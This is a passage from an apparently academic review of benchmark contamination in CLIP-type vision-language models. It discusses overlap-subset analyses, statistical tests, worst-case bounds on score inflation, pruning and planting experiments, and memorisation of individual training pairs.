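The left side, all minus clean, is how many points the model would lose if the auditor dropped the overlap subset. It is usually small because even a large gap in accuracy is scaled down by the overlap rate.

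Ramos and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation split, and it classified 54.18% of them correctly. It got 67.65% right among the 2,281 images they had flagged as leaked, and 53.54% among the others. The overlap rate is 2,281/50,000, or 4.56%, so

$$A-C=0.0456\times(67.65-53.54)=0.64\text{ points}$$

This agrees with the direct subtraction, 54.18 − 53.54. Their table gives 2,281 as the size of the clean subset too, but that must be a misprint, because the overall score is 54.18% only if the clean subset contains the other 47,719 images.

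The 2,281 images probably include the 271 with hard leakage (a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more). In a parallel test on ImageNet's own training split, the row for soft leakage has 1,680 images, which is exactly the sum of the hard and soft matches. If the 2,281 images do include the 271, the two rows show the same test at two thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | Flagged images | Overlap rate | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest | All minus clean |
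|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 271 | 0.54% | 60.15% | 54.15% | 0.03 points |
| 0.95 | 2,281 | 4.56% | 67.65% | 53.54% | 0.64 points |

The model could also have done better on the flagged images by luck, and a binomial test measures how likely that is. If the model's chance of success on every image were $C$, the probability of at least $k$ correct answers on $n$ flagged images would be

$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,C^{\,j}\,(1-C)^{n-j}$$

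At the threshold of 0.98, the model got 163 of 271 images right, compared with about 147 expected ($p \approx 0.03$). At 0.95, it got 1,543 right, compared with about 1,221 expected ($p < 10^{-40}$). Luck might explain the first result but not the second. With only 271 images, the 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy at 0.98 runs from 54.2% to 65.8%, and its lower end is very close to the accuracy on the clean subset.

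### CLIP's overlap study

This method comes from the CLIP paper. Radford and colleagues considered removing test images before training, but this required knowing every future benchmark in advance, and adding a new one would have meant retraining. They instead left the images in and measured the effect. For each of 35 datasets, they ran their duplicate detector, inspected the nearest neighbours, and set a threshold that kept precision high. They then scored one of their larger CLIP models on the whole dataset and on the subsets above and below the threshold.

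The detector found no overlap for nine datasets. Most of these were synthetic or specialised, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, and two contained only images newer than CLIP's training data. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap rate was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Overall accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets.

Running 35 tests should produce one or two results with $p$ below 0.05 by chance alone. Radford and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0014. Only two of the seven shifts met this threshold. The result for the 271 ImageNet images, with a $p$ of 0.03, would also have failed.

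As a second check, "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" calculated 99.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact for proportions and work for small samples. For five datasets, the interval ruled out equal accuracy on the overlapping and non-overlapping images. In two of those five, CLIP did worse on the overlapping images.

The largest gain was on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and the largest overlap was in Country211. Subtracting accuracy on the clean subset from accuracy on the full test set, then dividing by the overlap rate, gives the gap in accuracy between the overlapping and clean subsets.

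| Dataset | Overlap rate | All minus clean | Implied gap, $O-C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 12.1% | 0.6 points | about 5 points |
| Country211 | 21.5% | 0.2 points | about 1 point |

More than a fifth of the images in Country211 were in CLIP's training data, but CLIP did hardly any better on them, probably because their captions often didn't name the country.

They also pointed out weaknesses in their method. They could not check the detector's recall across 400 million images. On Kinetics-700, a collection of video clips, accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlap subset because many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many matches were different pictures of small objects such as birds or planes. They suspected subtler differences of this kind in other datasets and warned that these could hide a real effect as easily as create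 a false one.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) made a similar check for OpenCLIP in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They picked ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which consist of drawings and other renderings of ImageNet's classes, because these two benchmarks had the most pHash matches in LAION-400M. They removed the matching images and scored their best ImageNet model again.

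| Benchmark | Overlap rate | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy after removal | Implied accuracy on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 3.80% | 89.32% | 89.21% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.15% | 66.57% | 66.59% | 66.2% |

Cherti and colleagues concluded that duplicates were unlikely to affect their results. But they searched for duplicates in LAION-400M, while this model was trained on LAION-2B, which has more than five times as many pairs. Any test images with copies only in the larger corpus therefore stayed in the test. pHash also tends to produce false matches on plain backgrounds, which many sketches have, so some of the removed sketches were probably not in the training data.

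### Easier images or training on the test

All minus clean is not always equal to the inflation. Let $O_0$ be the accuracy the model would have reached on the overlap subset if those items had been missing from its training data. If their presence didn't affect its other answers, the inflation is $w(O-O_0)$, and all minus clean has two parts:

$$A-C=w\,(O-O_0)+w\,(O_0-C)$$

The second part is the difference in difficulty between the overlapping items and the others. It is zero only if a model that had never seen the overlapping items would score the same on them as on the rest.

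Copied images are probably easier than others. A newspaper is more likely to reprint the tram photograph if the tram and the van are clearly visible. LAION's filter then selects for images that CLIP can match to their text, which are probably also easy for similar models. If the OpenCLIP model would have got 65% of the 2,281 flagged images right even without the overlap, its inflation would be $0.0456\times2.65$, or 0.12 points, rather than 0.64.

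The ImageNet results suggest that difficulty plays a large part. If the 2,281 images include the 271 with hard leakage, the remaining 2,010 had a similarity between 0.95 and 0.98, and the model got 68.7% of them right, compared with 60.15% of the 271. If training on the test images were the main cause, identical copies should help at least as much as near matches, many of which may be different photographs of the same subject. A more plausible explanation is that images with many lookalikes on the web show common subjects in typical poses, which are easy for any model.

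Ramos and colleagues interpret the gap as strong evidence that the model benefited from exposure to the leaked images. They compared each overlap subset with a random subset of the same size. The model got 53.51% right on 271 random images and 54.84% on 2,281, both close to its overall score. Like the binomial test, this comparison confirms that subset size doesn't explain the gap. But it can't show whether copied images are easier, because a random subset is on average as hard as the whole benchmark.

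A better comparison is between flagged and unflagged images of the same class. If 40 of the flagged ImageNet images show trams, the auditor can compare the model's score on them with its score on unflagged trams, do the same for every other class, and average the differences, weighting each class by its number of flagged images. This corrects for differences in class mix, such as a flagged set with many trams and few rare insects. Within a class, the flagged images may still be clearer than the unflagged ones.

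An auditor can also test a second model, one that did not train on the overlapping items, as a control. The following figures are invented. They assume a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 100 were in model A's training data and none were in model B's.

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 overlap items | Accuracy on the 900 clean items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 68% | 70.2% |
| B | 65% | 70% | 69.5% |

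Model A's score on all items is 2.2 points higher than its score on the clean items. But model B did five points worse on the overlap items than on the others, so the overlap items seem to be harder. If they are harder for A by the same amount, A would have got 63% of them right without contamination, and its overall score is inflated by $0.10\times(90-63)$, or 2.7 points. This estimate assumes that the same items are hard for both models, so B should resemble A as closely as possible. The ideal control is the same model retrained without the test images.

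Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, call CLIP's analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that the overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. The objection is fair, and Radford and colleagues had raised it themselves. Wang and colleagues instead removed the images in each test set that were similar to training images, then scored CLIP again. However, this changes the score by exactly $A-C$, so their method relies on the same assumption.

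They found that accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images a program has altered to look like paintings. They took this difference as a sign that overlap helps CLIP on natural photographs. But these altered images are unlikely to be in a collection of ordinary photographs, so the images removed from Stylized ImageNet were probably lookalikes. If removing lookalikes raised that score, it could also have lowered the score on ImageNetV2.

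Wang and colleagues had no access to CLIP's training data, so they searched YFCC100M instead. CLIP's developers used only a filtered part of that collection, and about 15 million of its 100 million photographs have a title or description in natural English. Many of the matches may therefore have been with photographs that CLIP was not trained on.

### Errors in the split

Missed copies end up in the clean subset and raise its accuracy, which makes all minus clean too small. To see by how much, let $t$ be the true share of contaminated items and $r$ the detector's recall. Suppose there are no false matches, all items would have been equally hard, and the model's accuracy is $a_1$ on contaminated items and $a_0$ on the others. The true inflation is $t(a_1-a_0)$, but the auditor measures

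$$A-C=t\,(a_1-a_0)\times\frac{r\,(1-t)}{1-tr}$$

With a recall of 58% and a true contamination rate of 7.9%, the last factor is 0.56, so the auditor would report just over half of the inflation. When contamination is rare, the factor is close to the recall.

False matches, by contrast, add items the model never trained on to the overlap subset, which brings $O$ closer to $C$. They also raise $w$, and the two changes can cancel out. For example, if 100 of 1,000 items are copies, and the model gets 80% of the copies and 60% of the other items right, the all-minus-clean difference is $0.10\times20$, or 2 points. If the detector also flags 100 lookalikes, $O$ falls to 70%, but $w$ rises to 20%, so the difference is still 2 points.

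The errors from false matches cancel only if the lookalikes are as hard as the other clean items. The black frames in Kinetics-700 were much harder. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* reports almost only lookalikes in SLAKE, so a gap in accuracy there would mostly reflect whether standard views are easier. Lookalikes also dilute a real effect, and the smaller gap needs more images to reach statistical significance. Inspecting the matches before scoring is therefore worthwhile even when false matches cause no bias on average.

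### A worst-case bound

An auditor who can't estimate $O_0$ can still limit the damage. Without contamination, the model might at worst have got every overlapping item wrong, and at best every one right. So $O_0$ lies between 0 and 1, and

$$-w\,(1-O)\;\le\;\text{inflation}\;\le\;w\,O$$

The upper limit is the number of contaminated items the model answered correctly, divided by the number of items in the benchmark. For the 2,281 ImageNet images, it is $0.0456\times67.65$, or 3.1 points. The lower limit is −1.5 points, which would mean that contamination had lowered the score. For the 271 images with hard leakage, the upper limit is 0.33 points.

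The bound can be tighter on multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so if the model would have done at least that well without the overlap, the inflation is at most $w(O-0.25)$.

The bound holds only if $w$ includes all contaminated items. A detector with low recall underestimates $w$, so the auditor should then use an upper estimate of the contamination rate. In the invented benchmark with an estimated image exposure of 4.3% (95% interval 2.8% to 7.3%), inflation could be as high as 7.3 points if the model answered every contaminated item correctly.

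A caption search can supply the overlap rate when the auditor has no images. If $M$ is the caption match rate and $A_M$ the model's accuracy on the matched items, the verbatim pairs can't contain more correct answers than the matched items do. Therefore

$$\text{inflation from verbatim pairs}\;\le\;M\,A_M$$

Suppose 2% of the test captions have an exact match in the training data and the model gets 80% of those items right. These matches can have added at most 1.6 points to its score. With a match rate of 15% and the same accuracy, the limit is 12 points, which is too loose to be much use.

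Test images that appear in the training data with other text may raise the score further. In the invented benchmark with a match rate of 2% and an image exposure of 8.9%, verbatim pairs can add at most 2 points to the score, and all exposed images together can add at most 8.9.

Both limits also assume that a contaminated item affects only its own score. A model might learn a benchmark's style from leaked items and do better on the clean ones too. In retrieval tests, every caption competes with all the others, so a model that has learned which image a leaked caption belongs to may no longer rank that caption above the correct one for another image.

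### Wrong labels in the training data

Contamination can lower a score when the training data contain the wrong answer. For example, ImageNet's training split repeats some validation images under a different label. Ramos and colleagues tested two image classifiers trained on that split, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

| Validation images | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no identical copy in the training split | 49,211 | 81.18% | 83.65% |
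| identical copy with the same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| identical copy with a different label | 778 | 29.18% | 30.72% |

All minus clean is −0.81 points for ResNet-50 and −0.82 for ResNet-152. Removing the contaminated images would raise both scores.

These figures probably overstate the harm, again because the affected pictures may be harder than most. A picture that received two different labels may well fit both, for example because it shows two objects. A model that had never seen it might pick either label and be right about half the time. For ResNet-50, the contamination would then have lowered accuracy by $0.0156\times(50-29.2)$, or 0.3 points rather than 0.8. Still, 29% accuracy is well below half, which suggests that the classifiers had memorised the training labels.

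At the looser threshold of 0.95, another 891 validation images had a match in the training split, and the labels agreed for about 800 of them. ResNet-50 got 91% of the 891 right, compared with 81% of clean images. Also counting these images as overlap changes the all-minus-clean difference from −0.81 to −0.63 points. A difference close to zero can therefore hide a gain on some items and a loss on others. An auditor who can read the training labels should report the two groups separately.

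### Retrieval on Flickr30k

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP on retrieval, where the model must find the right caption for an image. They drew 200 images at random from each subset of Flickr30k, had the model search the same 31,783 captions for each one, and repeated this ten times. The table shows the share of images for which the model ranked the right caption first, with the standard deviation across the ten draws.

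| Images | Hard leakage | Soft leakage |
|---|---|---|
| leaked | 45.55 ± 1.19% | 34.90 ± 2.07% |
| not leaked | 36.00 ± 3.14% | 33.05 ± 3.56% |
| random | 34.30 ± 2.85% | 32.15 ± 3.56% |

The two random rows come from the same benchmark and should have equal scores on average, yet they differ by about two points. The soft-leakage gap of 1.85 points is no larger than that, so it may be noise, but the hard-leakage gap of 9.55 points is too large to be. The copies in LAION almost certainly lacked the annotators' captions, so either training on the images with different text raised the score, or the copied images were easier to begin with.

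Scores for leaked images also varied less from draw to draw. The sampling explains this better than the model's familiarity with the images, which is the cause Ramos and colleagues suggest. Their leakage rates imply that only about 230 Flickr30k images had hard leakage, so each draw of 200 contained most of the same images. Draws from such a small pool should have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, almost exactly what they found.

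Those 230 images make up 0.7% of Flickr30k. Multiplying that share by the gap of 9.55 points gives an increase of about 0.07 points in the score on the whole benchmark.

### Comparing models trained on different data

A few tenths of a point rarely matter when judging a single model, but they can decide which of two models ranks first. In the invented example, model A beat model B by 70.2% to 69.5%, but on the 900 items that neither had trained on, B won by 70% to 68%. If both models had learned from the same corpus, contamination would probably have helped both. Ramos and colleagues warn that the risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when the corpora differ.

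The worst-case bound can show whether a ranking would hold without contamination. If contamination has not lowered the second model's score, the first model's lead cannot be due to contamination alone when it exceeds $w\,O$ for the first model. Cherti and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with an OpenCLIP model of the same design, trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | COCO image retrieval, recall at five |
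|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 71.1% |

The 0.3-point gap on ImageNet is too small to rank the models, because an overlap of half a percent could account for it. On COCO, contamination would have to affect at least a tenth of the test to explain the 10-point gap. The searches of LAION-400M found between 1.1% and 4.6% of COCO's images, depending on the method. The rate in LAION-2B could be higher, but contamination alone is unlikely to explain so large a lead.

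The same reasoning limits Wang and colleagues' claim that overlap may partly explain CLIP's robustness to unusual images. On ImageNet-R, one CLIP model scored 69.3%, while a classifier of the same design trained on ImageNet scored 44.7%. Contamination could explain the whole difference only if it accounted for CLIP's correct answers on about a quarter of the benchmark. Overlap may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

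*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) compares CLIP with specialised models that learn new classes from a few examples. On CIFAR-FS, a test drawn from CIFAR-100, CLIP scored 98.5% using only the class names. The best specialised model scored 95.8% with five examples per class and 89.9% with one. Citing Radford and colleagues' study, Ferragu and colleagues report a 5% overlap for CIFAR-100 and a significant gain for CLIP, and they marked CLIP's CIFAR-FS result to flag the overlap.

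If the same 5% applies to CIFAR-FS, contamination could have added at most 4.9 points to CLIP's score. That is too little to explain all of CLIP's lead over the model with one example, but enough to explain its 2.7-point lead over the model with five examples. The real inflation is probably much smaller, since many of the CIFAR-100 matches were false.

Most comparisons lack even this much information, because researchers usually check only their own training data. Woo and colleagues removed the 15 test images they had confirmed as overlaps, then rescored their model, CAFT, and two others. No model's average moved by more than 0.02 points, and CAFT still led the better of the other two by 2.7 points. But those two started from a CLIP model trained on 400 million other pairs, which nobody searched for the test images. If their scores are inflated, CAFT's true lead is larger than 2.7 points.

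Developers who remove test images before training put their model at a similar disadvantage. *20/20 Vision Language Models* compared its training data with 62 benchmarks and removed 0.19% of that data, mostly because of tests that share image sources with common training datasets. A competitor that skipped this step may have trained on those items and scored higher as a result.

Overlap can be much greater in specialised fields, where training sets and benchmarks draw on the same few sources. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about whole-slide images, which are microscope scans of tissue. Most of the public training sets and benchmarks use patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection of tumour data. The training set WSI-Bench included all the test patients in the WSI-VQA benchmark and 92.3% of those in the SlideBench-VQA-TCGA benchmark.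 A second training set, PathGen-1.6M, included 70.8% to 94.3% of the patients in each of four benchmarks. A third, SlideInstruction+, shared no patients with any of them.

With overlap rates near 100%, the worst-case bound is useless, and there may be no clean subset left to score. Removing shared patients may still leave shared sites. WSI-VQA's own training and test splits have no patients in common, but every hospital or other site that supplied tissue for the test split also supplied some for training. A model could learn to recognise a site from how it prepares or scans slides, and use that to guess an answer.

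The researchers therefore treat the published models' scores on their new benchmark, which reuses some of these test questions, as upper bounds. This assumes that overlap never lowers a score. ImageNet's conflicting labels show that it sometimes does, so a model with heavy overlap could also be better than its score suggests.

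## Experiments that remove or plant test data

Splitting a benchmark into overlapping and clean items leaves one quantity unknown: the accuracy $O_0$ that the model would have reached on the overlapping items if it had never trained on them. To measure it, researchers have to change the training data and train another model. If $D$ is the training data, $T$ the test items in it and $A(D)$ the benchmark accuracy of a model trained on $D$, the inflation is

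$$A(D)-A(D\setminus T)$$

Both models answer the same questions, so it no longer matters whether the overlapping items are easier than the rest. But training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so even two models trained on the same corpus rarely get exactly the same score. A difference of a few tenths of a point means little unless the researchers repeat each run several times.

Training models for these experiments takes a lot of computation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP on about 200 million image-caption pairs, and each model took several days on eight A100 graphics processors. If each took four days, the 16 such models in their two main tables would have required 512 processor-days. Large generative models take far more computation to train, so experiments on them usually change only the last stage of training, which requires the least.

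A single training run can be enough if researchers add a random half of the benchmark to the training data. The two halves are equally hard on average, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates the effect of training on an item. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate leaves out anything the model learns from the planted half that also helps on the other half, such as the benchmark's style.

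### Removing similar images from LAION

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well on unusual images mainly because its training data contain very similar ones. They used six benchmarks with ImageNet's classes. ImageNet's validation split and ImageNetV2 consist of ordinary photographs. The other four are ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (drawings and other renderings), ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet-trained classifiers) and ObjectNet (objects in odd positions or from odd angles). Their images differ from ImageNet's training images by design, but may not differ from LAION's.

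Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine similarity between image embeddings from a CLIP model. CLIP got 35% of sketches right when the closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% when LAION contained a near-identical copy. This comparison has the usual weakness that sketches with many lookalikes may simply be easier, so they then retrained CLIP.

The researchers first removed duplicates and very similar images from their copy of LAION-400M, which left 199.8 million pairs and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. They then removed the 50, 100 or 150 million remaining images most similar to a benchmark, and accuracy fell much faster than when they removed images at random. On two tests that look nothing like ImageNet, one of handwritten digits and one of house numbers, accuracy rose in several cases. The loss was therefore specific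 to similar benchmarks, which is evidence against the explanation that the removed images were simply LAION's best.

Removing a quarter or more of a corpus is a blunt test. For the main experiment, they removed only images that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training split. For each test image $t_i$, let $s_i$ be its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image. They then removed every LAION image $x$ with

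$$\cos(t_i,x)>s_i$$

Suppose a test sketch shows a tram, and the closest image in ImageNet's training split has a similarity of 0.7 to it. The experiment removes every LAION image with a similarity above 0.7, including copies of the sketch and other tram sketches in the same style. The closest remaining LAION image is then no closer to the sketch than ImageNet's closest image. To make the two distances equal, the experiment also adds ImageNet's 1.1 million training images to the corpus, with captions of the form "a photo of a tram".

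They did this for each benchmark separately and then for all six together, training a new model each time. The combined pruning removed 12.4 million images, or about 6% of the corpus.

| Benchmark | Images removed for this benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after combined pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
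| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |

Only the accuracy losses on ImageNet-Sketch (5.4 points) and ImageNet-R (3.4 points) are clearly too large to be chance. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.3 points when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images similar to ImageNetV2, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. It also rose slightly after the combined pruning, although the paper's text describes a fall on all six benchmarks. The two large losses seem to be real, because similar losses (5.4 and 4.4 points) appeared when the team repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's training images.

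Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that very similar images contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not the main reason for it. A classifier trained on ImageNet that scores about 68% on the validation split would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained on pruned LAION data scored 44.78%, even though its closest training images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's. They attribute the 30-point difference to LAION's size and diversity.

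The comparison equalises only the distance to the closest image, and many more LAION than ImageNet images lie just beyond that distance. By one measure of closeness, the pruned LAION corpus still had 8.9 million images near the cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet's training split. Part of the 30 points may therefore still come from images only slightly less similar than those removed.

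### How much of the loss came from copies

The experiment removed copies of test images along with other similar images, so it doesn't measure the effect of contamination alone. A separate count of near-duplicates indicates how much copies could have contributed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R (1.0%). They found only 70 for ImageNet's validation split and none for ObjectNet.

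In the worst case, copies explain 3.1 of the 5.4 points lost on ImageNet-Sketch, so other similar images must have caused a large part of the loss. A more realistic estimate is that the copies added about 0.6 points to the score, assuming the model got 69% of the copied sketches right and would have got 50% right without the copies.

These figures depend on the detector. With pHash, Cherti and colleagues flagged 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R as having copies in LAION-400M. The ImageNet-Sketch rate is still slightly below the loss of 5.4 points on that dataset. The ImageNet-R rate is above the loss of 3.4 points, so copies could explain all of that loss, but only if the model got nearly every copied image right before the pruning and wrong afterwards.

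The results for ImageNet's validation split are even less informative about copies. ImageNet's own training split contains near-duplicates of 1,336 validation images, and both models were trained on them. LAION also contains so few near-duplicates that the pruning could hardly have changed the score.

A direct test would need a third model, trained on a corpus without the near-duplicates but with all the other similar images. Its score would separate the effect of the near-duplicates from that of the other similar images. However, if the effect is only about 0.6 points, a single pair of runs would be too noisy to detect it.

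*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much CLIP's skill with drawings and other renditions depends on seeing such images in training. The researchers used classifiers to collect 57 million natural photographs from LAION, excluding all renditions. They trained CLIP on this set and on smaller samples down to 4 million images, and compared each model with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary LAION data. At every size, the models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions. Broad exposure to drawings therefore explains a good deal of CLIP's skill with them, even when no training image is a copy of a test image.

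In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues also asked whether CLIP could learn to recognise a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. They found that it could, but only weakly, and that the result depended on which classes appeared in which style. Training images in the test style helped considerably when they showed only classes outside the test, but other selections of classes in that style made performance worse.

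Similarity can also raise scores when researchers use a benchmark to select training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the 100 million images in their baseline corpus that were closest to the six benchmarks. A model trained on this half scored 50.7% on average, the same as one trained on all 200 million. A model trained on a corpus of equal size, reduced only by removing redundant images, scored 43.7%. Removing near-duplicates of test images from the selected corpus would probably preserve most of this 7-point advantage, and an audit for copies would then not detect the selection.

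### Planting a benchmark during fine-tuning

The opposite experiment adds test items to a clean model's training data. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this to create models for trying out contamination tests. They fine-tuned two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters, on a benchmark's questions and answers for one to three passes.

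One of the benchmarks was RealWorldQA, which has 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs, many of them street scenes. Park and colleagues scored the models on 440 of these questions. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 got 52.05% right and Qwen2-VL 70.45%. The table shows how many points they gained. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Model | Parts trained | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
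|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | LoRA | +10.7 | +18.0 | +27.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | language model | +6.4 | +11.6 | +18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | language model and projector | +4.3 | +12.5 | +18.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | everything | +4.3 | +12.7 | +18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA | +8.9 | +17.1 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | language model | +4.3 | +8.2 | +14.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | language model and projector | +4.8 | +17.7 | +22.7 |
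| Qwen2-VL | everything | +4.3 | +7.7 | +17.1 |

A single pass raised the score by at least four points, and every further pass added more. With every training method, three passes raised Qwen2-VL's score on MMStar, a second benchmark, from 62% to more than 90%.

Training on reworded questions also raised scores. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question, trained the models on the one that shared the fewest word sequences with the original, and tested them on the original questions. After three passes over RealWorldQA without LoRA, Qwen2-VL gained 18 to 20 points, about as much as from the original wording. LLaVA-1.5 gained 11 to 12 points, compared with 18 to 19 from the original wording.

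Part of the gain could come from practice with the type of question, because the comparison model had no extra training. Lu, Miao and Lam (2024) controlled for this in *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models*. They collected 1,000 images from a gaming website in June 2024, after the release of the models they tested, and had GPT-4o write questions and answers, which they checked by hand. They fine-tuned one model on 90% of the data. For a second model, they replaced some of these training examples with the remaining 10%, the test set, so both models had the same amount of practice with the same type of question.

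They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, and ROUGE-1, which compares single words. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for InternVL 2.0, a model with two billion parameters.

| Passes | BLEU, clean | BLEU, contaminated | ROUGE-1, clean | ROUGE-1, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1047 | 0.1499 | 0.6250 | 0.7867 |
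| 10 | 0.1001 | 0.1748 | 0.6114 | 0.8973 |

Contamination raised BLEU by 43% after five passes and by 75% after ten. The clean model did not improve with more passes, so the growing gap must come from the test items. Many reference answers are a single word, such as "Statue", so ROUGE-1 is probably the better measure. Bunny, a second model, showed a similar gap. The test set has only about 100 images, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

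### Why fine-tuning overstates the effect

In these experiments, the test items make up a large part of the last data the model trains on. Park and colleagues used batches of 128 examples for LLaVA-1.5, so one pass over RealWorldQA takes about six weight updates, each using only test items. CLIP's training had about 390,000 updates. A test image with one copy in the corpus would appear in 32 of them, each time alongside 32,767 other pairs.

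Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training can weaken what the model has learned from the test items. The planted items also contain the question and correct answer in the benchmark's own format, while a web image may have a caption that does not describe it. Finally, Park and colleagues chose learning rates that ensured inflated scores. This makes sense for testing a detection method, but it means that their gains are not estimates of the effect of accidental contamination.

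Park and colleagues also tested a much lower concentration of test data. They mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples, so that about one example in 870 was a test item, and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.82%, one question out of 440 below the clean model's 52.05%, so its benchmark score was not inflated. Its accuracy on altered versions of the questions did fall, which they take as a sign of contamination.

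With 440 questions, this test could have missed a gain of two or three points. It is still the closest of their experiments to accidental contamination, though the test items were far more concentrated than a single copy in LAION would be. With less dilution, the gain had persisted, and LLaVA-1.5 improved by six to eight points in one pass without LoRA when RealWorldQA made up 6.7% of a mixture of six benchmarks.

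The number of passes, by contrast, is a reason to expect a larger effect. Park and colleagues define the degree of contamination as the number of copies of an item multiplied by the number of passes. One copy in CLIP's training data therefore has a degree of 32, and ten copies have a degree of 320, compared with at most 3 in their own experiments. The degrees are not directly comparable because the definition ignores how much other data the model sees. But a famous photograph that appears on hundreds of websites could well have a larger effect than the mixed-data experiment suggests.

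### Familiar subjects

A model can do well on a test image because it has seen that image or because it has seen many others of the same thing. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied the second effect for 4,029 concepts, such as class names and the nouns in test captions. For each concept, they searched five training corpora, including LAION-400M, and counted the pairs in which the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the object in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models.

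Performance rose with the logarithm of the count. If $f$ is the number of training pairs for a concept, accuracy is roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

so each tenfold increase in training pairs adds the same number of points. The correlations were mostly above 0.9, but Udandarao and colleagues averaged the concepts in groups of similar frequency first, which hides much of the variation between individual concepts.

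The corpus also contains more lookalikes of test images for common concepts, which might have explained the trend. Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to remove the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from the corpus of 200 million, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The same pattern appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions. Training on more examples of a concept therefore seems to help even without close matches to the test images, although common things may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

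An invented example shows how different this is from copying. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pairs of trams, each an image with a caption, and a tenfold increase would add 10 points to accuracy on trams. One more tram picture would then add $10\log_{10}(10{,}001/10{,}000)$, or about 0.0004 points. If that picture is the test photograph and the model memorises it with its answer, the model gets that test item right. For a rare snake with ten pairs, one more picture would add about 0.4 points even if it were not a test image.

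Popular subjects are probably also more common among a benchmark's overlapping items than among its clean ones, which would widen the score gap between the two groups even if the model had memorised nothing. Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!*, a test set of 290 concepts that are rare in all the corpora, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

### Memorising a single pair

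Two groups have shown directly that CLIP-type models retain information about individual training pairs. Both trained one model with a given pair and another without it, then compared how the two models handled that pair.

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision Language Models*, tested whether a caption could reveal objects in its picture that the caption doesn't mention. They gave the caption to two models, only one of which was trained on that caption and picture, and used each model to retrieve the closest images from a separate public collection. If the model trained on the pair retrieved images with more of the original picture's objects than the other model did, it had memorised something about the picture. One training image had the caption "Healthy Fruits Have Vitamin D" and showed 44 kinds of object, including oranges, carrots and lettuce. The model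 trained on it retrieved images with 39 of these kinds, and the other model retrieved images with only 10.

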